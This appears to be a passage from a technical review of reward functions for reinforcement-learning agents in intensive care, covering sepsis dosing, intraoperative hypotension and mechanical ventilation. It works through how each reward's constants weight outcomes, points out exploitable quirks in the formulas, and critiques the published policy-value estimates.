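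The square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Lactate is in millimoles per liter. The tanh function leaves small changes nearly as they are and flattens large ones, so its value stays between −1 and 1. At the end, the agent receives +15 if the patient survives and −15 if not.

Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of constants and chose a set to keep the intermediate reward from outweighing the terminal reward. The largest changes in lactate were far greater than the average change, so they used tanh to keep the lactate term between −2 and 2 at each step.

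Raghu and colleagues trained a neural network on data from 17,898 patients. Like the physicians, the resulting policy rarely gave vasopressors to patients with SOFA scores up to 15. Above 15, it differed from the physicians, and patients whose doses matched the policy no longer had the best outcomes. Raghu and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of data and advised against relying on the model for such patients. They also had little confidence in their estimate that the policy was better than the clinicians'. Their method combined importance weights with a model's predictions, but the policy always chose a single action, so one disagreement with the clinician reduced a patient's weight to zero and left the estimate for that patient dependent on the model's prediction alone.

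### What the agent earns

The constants determine how much changes in laboratory results count relative to survival. The rewards for survival and death differ by 30, so each percentage point in the chance of survival is worth 0.3. A fall of 1 in lactate earns 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52, as much as 5 percentage points of survival or a 12-point fall in SOFA, which is half the scale. SOFA rates six organ systems and lactate is one blood test, so this weighting seems unlikely to be intentional. The paper justifies the constants by their size relative to the terminal reward and gives no clinical reason for the balance between SOFA and lactate.

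The reward formula hardly penalizes high SOFA scores, although Raghu and colleagues say it does. The agent loses 0.025 per step whether a patient's score stays at 20 or at 1. A stable score can even be penalized more than a fluctuating one. If the score stays at 10 for two steps, the agent loses 0.05, but if it rises to 11 and then returns to 10, the loss of 0.125 and the gain of 0.125 cancel.

Lactate changes don't cancel in this way. Suppose lactate rises from 2 to 4 in one step and then falls to 3 and back to 2 in the next two. The agent receives

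−2 tanh(2) + 2 tanh(1) + 2 tanh(1) = −1.928 + 1.523 + 1.523 = +1.12

After one large rise and two small falls, the patient's lactate is back where it began, but the agent has received as much reward as it would for an increase of almost 4 percentage points in survival. Discounting at 0.99 per step reduces this gain only to 1.07. In potential-based shaping, the total would depend only on the patient's starting and final states, but here it also depends on the speed of each change, because tanh shrinks one large rise more than two small falls.

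The formula therefore rewards a fast rise followed by a slow fall, and it rewards slow recovery more than fast recovery. The agent earns 2.00 if lactate falls by 4 in a single step but 6.09 if it falls by 1 in each of four steps, even though the patient takes twelve hours longer to reach the same level.

This follows from the formula, but no one has observed a trained agent exploiting it. An agent could do so only if treatment affects the speed of these changes and the records show how. The terminal reward also limits the damage, since a treatment that clearly raised the risk of death would lose more reward than it gained. Still, lactate often rises quickly as sepsis sets in and falls gradually with treatment, so the mismatch can also arise in ordinary cases.

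The designers could have limited the reward for each step without this side effect by capping a score of the patient's state instead of the change in lactate. With a potential of −2 × tanh(lactate / 4), for example, a step could still never add or subtract much more than 2, and the discounted changes in potential would cancel when lactate left a level and later returned to it.

The SOFA term also penalizes the agent for starting vasopressors, because SOFA rates the circulation partly by vasopressor dose. A patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor has 1 point for circulation, and starting norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, raises that to at least 3. The agent therefore loses 0.25 before the patient has responded to the drug. Under these constants, that is equivalent to less than 1 percentage point of survival, but the penalty grows if designers give SOFA more weight.

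### The same reward with other weights

*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) adopts all of these constants, citing the 2017 work, and applies them to 90-day mortality. Other papers have changed the weights. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps the lactate term but deducts 1 for each point that SOFA rises, deducts a further 0.1 × SOFA at every step, and sets the terminal reward at +25 or −25.

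| Reward | Gap between survival and death | Lactate falls by 1, in percentage points of survival | SOFA falls by 1, in percentage points of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Raghu and colleagues | 30 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| 2022 variant | 50 | 3.0 | 2.0, plus 0.2 for each later step at the lower score |

In the 2022 variant, a fall of 1 in lactate earns the same immediate reward as a fall of about 1.5 SOFA points, instead of 12. The constants in both papers were chosen by experiment, yet they give very different relative weights to improvements in lactate and SOFA.

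The step-by-step deduction in the 2022 variant does penalize high SOFA scores, but it can also favor an earlier death when a patient can't be saved. If a patient with a score of 10 will die whatever the agent does, dying now gives a total reward of −25, while surviving ten more steps and then dying gives −35, before discounting. This is the reverse of the problem with the stable patient whom the agent never discharges, because a deduction at every step favors short episodes. The designers were concerned with the first 24 hours after onset, or six steps, and over so short a time the deductions can't outweigh the gap of 50 between survival and death.

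### Three rewards on one set of records

Luo and colleagues compared the survival reward and Raghu's reward with a third, based on the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which British hospitals calculate from vital signs to spot patients who are getting worse. Luo and colleagues rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1, as a stand-in for the probability of death. The agent loses the rescaled score at every step and a further 1 if the patient dies. They prepared the data the same way for all three rewards and used death in hospital as the outcome, because they considered it more closely tied to treatment than death within 90 days.

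The common scale still weights the parts of the reward, although Luo and colleagues present it as a way to avoid tuning those weights. The agent loses 3 if a patient spends ten steps at a rescaled score of 0.3 and survives, but only 1.3 if the patient dies after one step at that score. In the test data, the clinicians' average return was −4.39. Death subtracts only 1, so at least 3.39 of that loss came from the warning scores, which means the reward mostly measures how ill patients were and for how long.

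That may be part of the reason the NEWS2 reward is easier to learn. With the other two rewards, the largest errors in predicted returns occurred where the predictions were highest, which Luo and colleagues took as a sign that their models had not captured the terminal reward. The NEWS2 reward didn't produce this pattern. A model can predict this reward reasonably well without being good at predicting who dies.

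The choice of reward also changed which algorithm performed best. Luo and colleagues counted how often each policy ranked first across their measures. With the NEWS2 reward, the deep Q-network, a standard algorithm, ranked first most often. With the survival reward, conservative Q-learning did, which lowers its estimates for unfamiliar treatments. With the SOFA and lactate reward, a model that only imitated clinicians ranked first more often than any of the reinforcement learning agents.

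Some of these wins are doubtful. Under the NEWS2 reward, weighted importance sampling gave the deep Q-network −3.79 and random treatment −3.84, both better than the clinicians' −4.39. Since even random treatment appeared to beat the clinicians, the evaluation is probably at fault, and the deep Q-network's similar score is no more reliable. The network's choices also differed greatly from the doctors', scoring 0.06 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for the imitating model.

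The experiment scores each agent by the reward it was trained on, so it can rank algorithms under each reward but can't rank the rewards. A better test would train one algorithm on several rewards and judge the resulting policies by the same outcome. Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, returned to the sepsis data with standardized rewards and again argued for comparing agents with simple rules and imitation models. Luo also recommended reporting separate results for different patient groups, since an agent may help only some of them.

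### Adding a guideline penalty

In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Raghu's reward to train a language model called SepsisAgent. Before it prescribes a treatment, SepsisAgent can use a simulator to predict how the patient would respond to several options. The simulator is a neural network trained on records from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the same database. SepsisAgent first learned from worked examples and recorded decisions, and then by reinforcement learning on simulated patients.

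The reward keeps all of Raghu's constants and deducts 10 for violating sepsis guidelines. One guideline calls for vasopressors if mean arterial pressure stays below 65 mmHg after adequate fluids. Since the rewards for survival and death differ by 30, the agent should follow the guideline unless breaking it would raise the chance of survival by at least 33 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues then multiply the total by 0.1 and clip it to the range from −2 to 2 to make training more stable. Leaving intermediate rewards aside, a violation lowers the total for a surviving patient from 1.5 to 0.5. For a patient who dies, it lowers the total from −1.5 to −2.5, which is clipped to −2, so the penalty is half as large as intended. Clipping also usefully limits what the agent could gain from lactate, because a surviving patient can add at most 5 points of intermediate reward, before scaling, to the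 15 for survival.

SepsisAgent followed the guidelines in 97.95% of its decisions, compared with 94.76% for clinicians. Learning from examples had already raised the original language model's rate from 78.00% to 96.89% before the penalty applied. The last stage added about 1 percentage point, but it combined the penalty with every other part of the reward, so the penalty may not have caused that gain.

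Better evidence of safety comes from two rules that Wu and colleagues kept out of training. A decision breaks the first rule if a patient with dangerously low blood pressure gets no vasopressor and little or no fluid, and the second if a patient with high blood pressure gets a large vasopressor dose. SepsisAgent broke the first rule in 0.08% of decisions and the second in 0.14%, compared with 0.35% and 0.19% for clinicians. In a sample of 241 cases that medical experts checked, three general-purpose language models with access to the same simulator overdosed patients in 7% to 10% of cases, compared with 0.8% for SepsisAgent. Wu and colleagues found that these models chose treatments for immediate improvements, such as a recovery in blood pressure, without accounting for the later harm from too much treatment. Komorowski and colleagues had warned about the same behavior in junior doctors.

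The estimates of the policy's overall value are less convincing. Weighted importance sampling gave SepsisAgent 11.14 and the clinicians 5.27, while an older reinforcement learning agent scored 12.07. A variant that assigns weights step by step gave SepsisAgent 23.40 and the clinicians 10.82. But the two methods should give the clinicians the same score, because their own policy needs no reweighting. The variant averages the rewards at each step over only those patients whose records have not ended, so its scores depend partly on when records end. Suppose one patient's record ends at the first step and another's at the second, both with a reward of 15. The average return is 15, but the variant adds 7.5 for the first step to 15 for the second and gets 22.5.

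The simulator is another weak point, because the agent's reward during reinforcement learning is calculated from the simulator's predictions. Wu and colleagues give an abridged example, the treatment of a 76-year-old man with a lactate of 2.6 and acceptable blood pressure. The simulator predicted a lactate of 2.3 after a low dose of fluid, 2.8 after a medium dose and 1.3 after a very high dose. The lactate term of the reward would be 0.58, −0.39 and 1.72, respectively. SepsisAgent chose the very high dose, citing the improvement in lactate and blood pressure. There is no obvious medical reason why a medium dose should do worse than both a low and a very high one. The simulator's next set of results also included a negative level of a liver enzyme, which is impossible.

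## Penalties for doses that clinicians consider dangerous

After publishing the AI Clinician, Komorowski and several colleagues reworked it with safety engineers from the University of York. According to Festor and Komorowski in the university's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), the York researcher Yan Jia had noticed that no hard-coded rule would stop the agent from recommending an obviously dangerous treatment. The team therefore added hazard penalties to the survival reward.

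### Four hazards and a 30-point penalty

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazards that cover giving too little or too much of both fluids and vasopressors. Each hazard pairs a dose with a patient's condition, based on mean arterial pressure and, in two cases, central venous pressure. Doctors measure central venous pressure in a large vein near the heart as a rough guide to whether a patient has enough fluid.

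| Hazard | Patient's condition (pressures in mmHg) | Hazardous dose | How often clinicians gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid per hour | 15,630 of 29,089 cases (54%) |
| Excess vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min, the top dose level | 2,986 of 118,869 cases (3%) |
| Fluids withheld | Arterial pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | No fluids | 356 of 661 cases (54%) |
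| Excess fluids | Arterial pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 liters of fluid accumulated | More than 240 ml per hour, the top dose level | 3,517 of 9,409 cases (37%) |

Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points wherever a clinician's recorded decision matched one of these hazards and retrained the agent on the same kind of records. They found by trial and error that 30 points was necessary and sufficient to change the policy.

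If survival and death still differed by 200 points, a penalty of 30 was equivalent to a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. The retrained agent should therefore choose a hazardous dose only if it estimates that the dose will raise the chance of survival by at least that much. The team picked the penalty for its effect on the policy and did not choose this threshold on clinical grounds.

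In the training data, clinicians made hazardous decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 data points, or 2.2%. (The counts in the table total 1,000 more than this, perhaps because some decisions match two hazards.) Across the same data points, the original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 hazardous decisions and the retrained one 18,929. Festor and colleagues correctly describe this as a 12% reduction from the clinicians' total, but the original agent had already achieved more than half of that reduction without the penalty. Adding the penalty reduced the agent's hazardous decisions by 1,150, or 5.7%.

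### Why most of the hazardous choices remained

A penalty equivalent to 15 percentage points of survival should have had a larger effect. Leaving a patient with a blood pressure below 55 almost untreated is unlikely to improve the chance of survival by that much, let alone in thousands of cases.

One likely reason is the confounding that affects all of these agents. Festor and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which patients would receive a hazardous decision. Patients whose low blood pressure went untreated tended to have lower SOFA scores and lactate, and were less often sedated. Because they were healthier in other respects, they would have survived more often anyway, and an agent learning from their records could overrate doing nothing by more than 30 points.

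The way the AI Clinician represents patients may also have weakened the penalty. If the retrained version, like the original, recommended one treatment for each cluster of patients, a cluster could include patients on both sides of the 55 mmHg threshold. If one in ten of the untreated patients in a cluster had a pressure below 55 mmHg, the average penalty for giving no treatment would be 3 points instead of 30, or 1.5 percentage points of survival. The agent might then keep recommending no treatment for the whole cluster, including the patients the rule was meant to protect. That would also explain why smaller penalties had no effect.

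An action filter that checked the patient's actual blood pressure would not have this problem, and designers would not have to decide how much weight to give a penalty relative to survival. Some designers use both methods. The sepsis agent in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) has a reward based on SOFA with a deduction for vasopressor use, and a separate safety constraint that limits lactate to 8.5 mmol/L.

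An agent can also satisfy a threshold rule without solving the problem behind it. Even the smallest dose of vasopressor ends the "untreated low pressure" hazard, and the second-highest vasopressor level never counts as an overdose. The retrained agent recommended more low-dose vasopressors than the original. Festor and colleagues suggest that it was correcting untreated low pressure, and they may well be right. But token and adequate doses earn the same reward, and the hazard counts don't distinguish between them.

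### What the doctors may have known

Clinicians left low pressure untreated in 53.7% of the cases where the rule required treatment. Either intensive-care doctors make a dangerous mistake more often than not, or the rule omits information that they had. The 2.5% rate for excess vasopressor looks much more like an error rate. Festor and colleagues suspect that some very sick patients in those cases had needed a high dose earlier and that staff then left them on it by mistake.

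The paper gives several reasons why doctors might deliberately break a rule. They may tolerate low blood pressure in a patient who is otherwise fairly well, or raise blood pressure after bleeding around the brain, when the arteries can go into spasm. Some doctors were probably caring for dying patients. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment, but they accept that some remained in the data. Festor and Komorowski's blog post nevertheless calls the listed treatments "unquestionably dangerous", which is a stronger claim than the paper's caveats allow.

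Care at the end of life can also distort what an agent learns. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, note that doctors often stop vasopressors when a patient moves to comfort care, and that MIMIC-III does not label these decisions. They took a model trained to imitate clinicians' doses and gave it patient records with progressively higher lactate values, leaving everything else unchanged. Guidelines recommend more treatment as lactate rises, but the model's doses fell to about 15% below their starting level before partly recovering. Ren and Liao attribute the drop to comfort care, which is plausible, but they could not check this directly without labels, and raising lactate alone produces some patient records that are very unlikely to occur in reality. The imitation model scored slightly better on fitted Q-evaluation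 than their own alternative, whose doses rose with lactate.

For a patient who wants full treatment, a penalty on untreated low pressure discourages this error, even if the doctors in the records had good reasons not to treat, because the agent is learning what to do for other patients. Missing context is more harmful when the unusual treatment is right for the current patient. For example, if its data don't show that a patient has spasm in the brain's arteries, the agent will lose 30 points for choosing the correct dose.

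### Policy values of 0, 99.5 and 90

Festor and colleagues estimated the value of each policy from the records. The clinicians' policy scored 0, the original AI Clinician 99.5 and the retrained version 90. The researchers concluded that the penalty had made the agent safer without substantially reducing its performance.

These values are hard to accept. On a scale from −100 to +100, a value of 99.5 means that 99.75% of patients survive, before discounting. With the original discount factor of 0.99, that value is impossible for stays of ordinary length, since a patient who survives a stay of 14 steps contributes only about 88. The clinicians' value of 0 would mean that half of their patients died, but Komorowski and colleagues reported a death rate of 22.5%, which corresponds to a value of about 55. An evaluation that misses the clinicians' known results by that much is weak evidence about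 an untried policy.

The fall from 99.5 to 90 is also hard to interpret, because the two agents were scored with different rewards. As Festor and colleagues note, the estimate depends on the reward function, and the added penalties would lower it even if the same patients survived. For a 14-step stay in which 1.9% of decisions are hazardous, the penalties average about 8 points, which is most of the difference. The drop therefore doesn't show whether survival got worse or stayed the same. Scoring both policies on survival alone would at least have made them comparable.

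The hazard counts are better evidence because they require no estimate of what would have happened to the patients. The retrained agent breaks the four rules somewhat less often, but this doesn't show that fewer patients would come to harm. Festor and colleagues did not try to measure outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions.

### Sudden changes in vasopressor dose

These four hazards concern a single dose, but a sequence of individually acceptable doses can be dangerous too. The body clears norepinephrine within minutes, so an abrupt cut can make blood pressure collapse, and an abrupt increase can raise it too far or disturb the heart's rhythm. Clinicians therefore change the dose gradually.

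Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained an agent with Raghu's SOFA and lactate reward, using 90-day survival for the terminal reward. They looked for the largest possible jump in vasopressor dose between two steps, from none to the top level (median 0.786 µg/kg/min) or the reverse. Clinicians had made such a jump in 2.6% of the 2,160 test patients, while the agent recommended one in 35%.

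The test somewhat exaggerates how abruptly the agent would change doses at the bedside. It used recorded patients, whose condition at each step reflected the doses clinicians had given. A patient who had received the agent's first recommended dose would have been in a different condition at the next step, and the agent might then have recommended a less abrupt change. Still, nothing in the reward discouraged jumps, and a doctor who consulted the agent now and then would see recommendations much like these.

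Jia and colleagues did not change the reward. They added the change from the previous dose to the description of the patient's state, and they added a term to the *loss function*, the measure of error that the neural network minimizes during training. The new term was

λ × max(|recommended dose − previous dose| − 0.75, 0)

where λ sets its weight. It is zero unless the dose changes by more than 0.75 µg/kg/min. A penalty in the reward works differently, because it becomes part of the return. The agent then learns to avoid not only a jump but also earlier decisions that are likely to make one necessary. A loss term acts only on the recommendation at hand.

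After both changes, the share of patients with a maximal jump fell from 35% to 7.9%, still three times the clinicians' rate. The paper reports the two changes only in combination, so it isn't clear which of them helped. The formula as printed may have had little effect. Training makes tiny changes to a network's weights that reduce the loss, but a tiny change almost never alters which of five dose levels the network ranks highest. The printed term would therefore not guide the training, although the team's code may implement it differently. The new information about the previous dose could explain most of the drop, since an agent can't learn to avoid jumps without knowing what the last dose was.

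The safer policy had an estimated value of 8.07, compared with 10.9 for the first policy and 7.16 for the clinicians. All three were evaluated with the same reward, so this comparison is fairer than the one between the two versions of the AI Clinician. Abrupt dosing scored better under this reward. Either sudden jumps in dose help patients, which no clinician on the team believed, or the reward and the records fail to capture the harm.

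For a follow-up paper, *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine learning engineers worked backward through the whole treatment process to find what could cause a sudden change in dose. They listed 19 possible causes, including a coarse reward function, a kinked line, a failed pump, a nurse's miscalculation and a doctor who accepts a bad recommendation because they trust the machine too much. Changing the reward would not address most of these causes.

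### Low blood pressure during surgery

A penalty can also apply to the patient's condition, whatever dose the agent chose. In *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues (2026) penalized low blood pressure during major surgery, which often precedes kidney injury. Their data covered 50,021 operations at one Florida hospital. Every 15 minutes, the agent chose among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. It received +15 if the patient had no acute kidney injury within three days and −15 otherwise. It also lost 1.75 for each step at which mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg or 20% below the patient's usual level.

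Avoiding a kidney injury earns 30 points, and each step of low pressure carries a penalty of 1.75. Without discounting, the penalties for 17 steps, a little over four hours, add up to 29.75 points, about the same as for one injury. The average operation lasted 16 steps, so low pressure throughout would lead to a penalty of 28 points, almost as much as for the injury that the penalty is meant to help prevent.

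One step of low pressure therefore lowers the reward as much as a rise of 5.8 percentage points in the risk of kidney injury. The study's own data suggest a much weaker link. Kidney injury followed 12% of operations with low pressure and 10% of those without. Even if low pressure caused the whole difference, those 2 percentage points would lower the reward by only 0.6 points, about a third of the deduction for a single step. Other research supports the link but doesn't settle whether it is causal. *Association of intraoperative hypotension and acute kidney injury in noncardiac surgery patients* (Runge, Grundmann and Mucha, 2025) found an independent association in a European registry. The larger deduction could still be reasonable if low pressure does other harm, to the heart for example, but it would then represent a second objective and not just signal the risk of kidney injury.

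All of this assumes that the agent receives the 15 points once. The paper mentions giving them only at the end of surgery as an alternative the team tried, which suggests that the main version gave them at every step. In that case, a kidney injury lowers the total reward by 480 points over an average operation, and the 28 points for constant low pressure matter little by comparison.

The 2025 preprint of the study, Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues' *Learning optimal treatment strategies for intraoperative hypotension using deep reinforcement learning*, reverses the signs of the kidney reward, so that an injury earns +15. This was evidently an error in the text, since operations followed by kidney injury had lower returns. The journal version corrects it.

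The trained agent matched the doctors' vasopressor dose 69% of the time, and recommended a lower dose in 21% of cases and a higher one in 10%. It also recommended slightly less fluid on average. Its estimated value was higher than that of the doctors' treatment, random treatment or no drugs. Kidney injury was least common among patients whose doses were close to the agent's recommendations. As with the AI Clinician, that pattern could arise because difficult operations lead to both unusual doses and more injuries.

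Adiyeke and colleagues also tried a reward for stability. It gave +3 for each step with normal pressure, −3 for each step outside the normal range and a further −3 for a sudden change of more than 20%. The team dropped this reward because the agent acted less like the doctors and higher returns were associated with more kidney injury.

The reward's constants may explain this. If the kidney reward came once, at the end, a patient with normal pressure for 16 steps and a kidney injury would earn 48 − 15 = 33. A patient with normal pressure for only half of the operation and no kidney injury would earn 0 + 15 = 15. Longer operations may have made the problem worse, because each extra step with normal pressure earned another 3 points, and longer operations may also be harder on the kidneys. The team found the fault by comparing returns with the outcome they cared about, which doesn't require estimating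 how an untried policy would perform.

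## Ventilator settings rewarded by safe ranges and ventilator-free days

IntelliLung, an agent that recommends ventilator settings, earns reward for each hour in which the patient's blood gases, blood pressure and heart rate stay within limits that doctors consider safe. It also earns reward when patients come off the ventilator early. Yousuf, Li and colleagues first described the agent in *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions* in 2025 and published a revised account in 2026.

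### What a ventilator controls

A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs of patients who can't breathe well enough on their own. Earlier agents chose two or three of its settings. IntelliLung chooses six:

- The *mode* determines whether staff set the volume of each breath or its pressure.
- *Tidal volume* is the amount of air in each breath.
- *Driving pressure* is the extra pressure that pushes each breath in.
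- *PEEP* (positive end-expiratory pressure) is the pressure left between breaths, which keeps the lungs from collapsing.
- *Respiratory rate* is the number of breaths per minute.
- *FiO2* is the percentage of oxygen in the supplied air, from 21% (ordinary air) to 100%.

Bigger or more forceful breaths clear more carbon dioxide from the blood, but they also stretch the lungs and can injure them. Guidelines therefore favor small breaths and limited pressure, even if the patient's blood gases are then imperfect. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 37% to 42% of patients received this lung-protective ventilation.

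Mortality is a poor measure of how well the ventilator was set because, as in sepsis, it depends heavily on how ill the patients were to begin with. It also leaves out some of the harm. Yu and colleagues point out that early lung injury can cause long-term complications in survivors.

### From mortality to a severity score

VentAI, an agent from 2021, instead learned from a reward based on mortality. It used 11,943 periods of ventilation and chose tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2 every four hours. Its estimated return was 83.3 in the original database and 84.1 in a second one. Both estimates come from old records, so they have the same weaknesses as the AI Clinician's estimate of 84.5.

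Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept a terminal reward of +1 for 90-day survival and −1 for death, and added an intermediate reward to help their agent, DeepVent, learn. The addition is based on APACHE II, a severity score that intensive-care doctors use to predict deaths. At each step before the last, DeepVent receives

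r = (next score − current score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

APACHE II scores rise as patients get sicker, so the printed formula rewards deterioration. The sign is probably a misprint, because the paper describes the term as encouraging improvement, although the conference version has the same sign.

Kondrup and colleagues removed FiO2 and respiratory rate from the score before using it. A patient who is short of oxygen may need a high FiO2 for a while, and a reward for "normal" values would discourage the agent from providing it. The sepsis reward based on SOFA has this flaw, since starting a vasopressor raises the SOFA score.

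The discount factor may matter more than the severity score. After a search, the team chose 0.75 per four-hour step, which is very low. DeepVent treats patients for up to 72 hours, or 18 steps, so the reward difference of 2 between survival and death can shrink to 2 × 0.75¹⁷, or 0.015, at the first step. By the usual scoring rules, the shortened APACHE II scale spans a little under 50 points, so a one-point change at that step shifts the reward by about 0.02, which is more than the discounted difference between survival and death.

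The evaluation used survival alone, so DeepVent can be compared with a version trained without the severity score. Fitted Q-evaluation gave DeepVent 0.743, the other version 0.729 and the physicians 0.502. A score of 0.502 is impossible for 18-step records with a discount of 0.75, so the team presumably used a much weaker discount here. If we ignore discounting, 0.502 means that 25% of patients died, and 0.743 means that 13% would die under DeepVent. It is hard to believe that changing three ventilator settings for three days would halve deaths. The intermediate reward accounts for only 0.7 percentage points of the supposed gain.

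### One hour of IntelliLung's reward

Yousuf and colleagues trained their agents on one-hour steps from 12,572 patients in three public databases, two American and one Swiss, with 1.25 million hours of ventilation in total. The reward for each hour has three parts:

r = safe-range reward − 1 + w × (ventilator-free days / 28)

The safe-range reward is a weighted sum over the patient's measurements, and each one counts only if it is in its safe range. Paper Notes' *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions*, a summary of the paper's revised version, lists seven measurements. Experts from several hospitals agreed on them and their weights.

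| Measurement | What it describes | Settings that affect it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| PaO2 | Oxygen pressure in arterial blood | FiO2, PEEP |
| SaO2 | Oxygen saturation, from a blood sample | FiO2, PEEP |
| SpO2 | Oxygen saturation, from a sensor on the skin | FiO2, PEEP |
| PaCO2 | Carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood | Respiratory rate, size of breaths |
| pH | Acidity of the blood | Respiratory rate, size of breaths |
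| Mean arterial pressure | Blood pressure | PEEP, which can lower it |
| Heart rate | Circulation | Mostly indirect |

Three of the seven targets measure oxygen, and two of those are different readings of the same quantity, so a patient who is short of oxygen can miss three targets at once. None of the seven measures the strain on the lungs. An agent that achieves perfect blood gases with dangerously forceful breaths gets the full safe-range reward, and it loses reward only if the resulting injury keeps the patient on the ventilator longer.

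The deduction of 1 is a time penalty. Without it, an agent could keep collecting reward by leaving a stable patient on the ventilator, like the agent in the earlier example that never discharged its patient. The safe-range reward is at most 1, so with the penalty, an hour with every measurement in range earns 0 from these two parts, and any other hour earns less.

*Ventilator-free days*, a common outcome in clinical trials, are the days within a fixed period that a patient spends alive and off the ventilator. The period was 28 days in the first version of the reward and 30 in the revised one. The count stops if the patient has to go back on the ventilator.

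Consider a patient who spends seven days on the ventilator and then recovers, which gives 21 ventilator-free days. Suppose for simplicity that the seven measurements have equal weights, and let w be 0.5, the weight chosen for the revised version. In an hour when only the heart rate is out of range, the agent receives

6/7 − 1 + 0.5 × 21/28 = −0.143 + 0.375 = +0.232

If all three oxygen measurements are out of range instead, it receives −0.429 + 0.375, or −0.054.

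The agent receives the ventilator-free-days term for every hour on the ventilator. The designers calculate the term afterward from the complete record, because its size depends on the patient's outcome. They first tried giving it once, at the end, but the result was very sensitive to its weight, w. A large weight made the safe ranges irrelevant, and a small one had too little influence on decisions early in the stay. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a reward given after a week on the ventilator counts for only 18% of its full value at the start. A weaker discount would have helped, but it also makes estimates from limited records less reliable. Giving the term every hour lets a small weight influence decisions throughout the stay.

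### How the survival reward swamped the safe ranges

Yousuf and colleagues tested whether the agents' value estimates reflected the safe ranges. For each recorded episode, they compared the average estimate with the average safe-range reward and with the episode's length. They did this for three reward functions, two of which gave +100 for survival and −100 for death.

| Reward used in training | Correlation with safe-range reward | Correlation with episode length |
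|---|---|---|
| Safe ranges and ventilator-free days | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Safe ranges and mortality | 0.04 | −0.33 |
| Mortality alone | −0.04 | −0.31 |

In the second row, the agent did receive reward for safe ranges, but its estimates barely reflected them because the terminal reward had a much larger effect. An average episode lasts about 97 hours. With equal weights, having one measurement out of range for that whole time lowers the discounted return by about 9 points. A patient with a 50% risk of death has an expected terminal reward 80 points lower than one with a 10% risk. After discounting, that difference is 30 points at the start of an average episode and nearly 80 toward the end. The estimates therefore mostly reflect how likely the patient is to die.

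This is good evidence that adding clinical knowledge to a reward can have almost no effect if another part of the reward is much larger. The result depends on the choice of 100, so it doesn't show that mortality rewards always do this. The revised version tried other weights, but according to Paper Notes, the mortality reward produced estimates that tracked ventilator-free days well only at a weight of 100. At that weight, the correlation with safe ranges was 0.13, which is higher than 0.04 but still low.

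The comparison provides less support for including ventilator-free days. The correlation of 0.37 was about as high when the team left that term out, so the safe ranges may account for nearly all of it. The new reward was also meant to favor shorter ventilation, but its estimates were no more closely related to episode length than those from the reward based on safe ranges and mortality. In the revised version, a weight of 0.5 per hour modestly raised the correlation with ventilator-free days, from 0.48 to 0.56.

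All of these figures describe an agent's estimates for treatment that clinicians had already given. An agent rewarded for safe ranges should assign higher values to episodes with measurements in range, and the test confirms that it does. The test does not show whether the agent's recommendations would keep more patients in range.

### Does hourly payment reward longer ventilation?

An hourly bonus would normally encourage an agent to prolong the episode. Yousuf and colleagues argue that their reward avoids this because the ventilator-free-days term falls to zero as ventilation approaches the limit. They say a mortality reward, which doesn't shrink this way, would be unsuitable to give every hour.

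The argument is right about very long stays but not about shorter ones. Take a patient who survives after d days on the ventilator, never goes back on it and has every measurement in range, so that only the ventilator-free-days term remains. The agent collects w × (28 − d)/28 in each of 24d hours. Without discounting, the total is proportional to d(28 − d), which is highest at d = 14. With a discount of 0.99 per hour, the total is

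w × (28 − d)/28 × (1 − 0.99²⁴ᵈ) / 0.01

which is highest at about 7.4 days. This calculation is a derivation from the formula, not a result from the paper. With w = 0.5 it gives:

| Days on the ventilator | Bonus per hour | Total, no discounting | Total, discount of 0.99 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 11.6 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 32.1 | 23.0 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 63.0 | 30.6 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 84.0 | 24.1 |
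| 21 | 0.13 | 63.0 | 12.4 |
| 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A patient who comes off the ventilator after one day has the best outcome in the table, but the agent receives three times as much reward for a patient who stays on it for a week. The 30-day limit in the revised version moves the two peaks slightly later, to 15 and 7.7 days.

Real patients' measurements are not always in range, and each hour with one out of range reduces the total. If the one-day and seven-day stays have the same share of measurements out of range, the one-day stay scores higher once that share exceeds about a third.

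The reported policy values suggest that the penalties usually outweighed the positive rewards. The clinicians' policy scored −8.83 in the first version, which a steady loss of 0.14 per hour over an average episode would produce. When the average hourly reward is negative, ending ventilation sooner raises the total. But the hourly reward may still be positive for some patients. These would be the stable patients with a good prognosis, who are most likely to be ready to breathe on their own.

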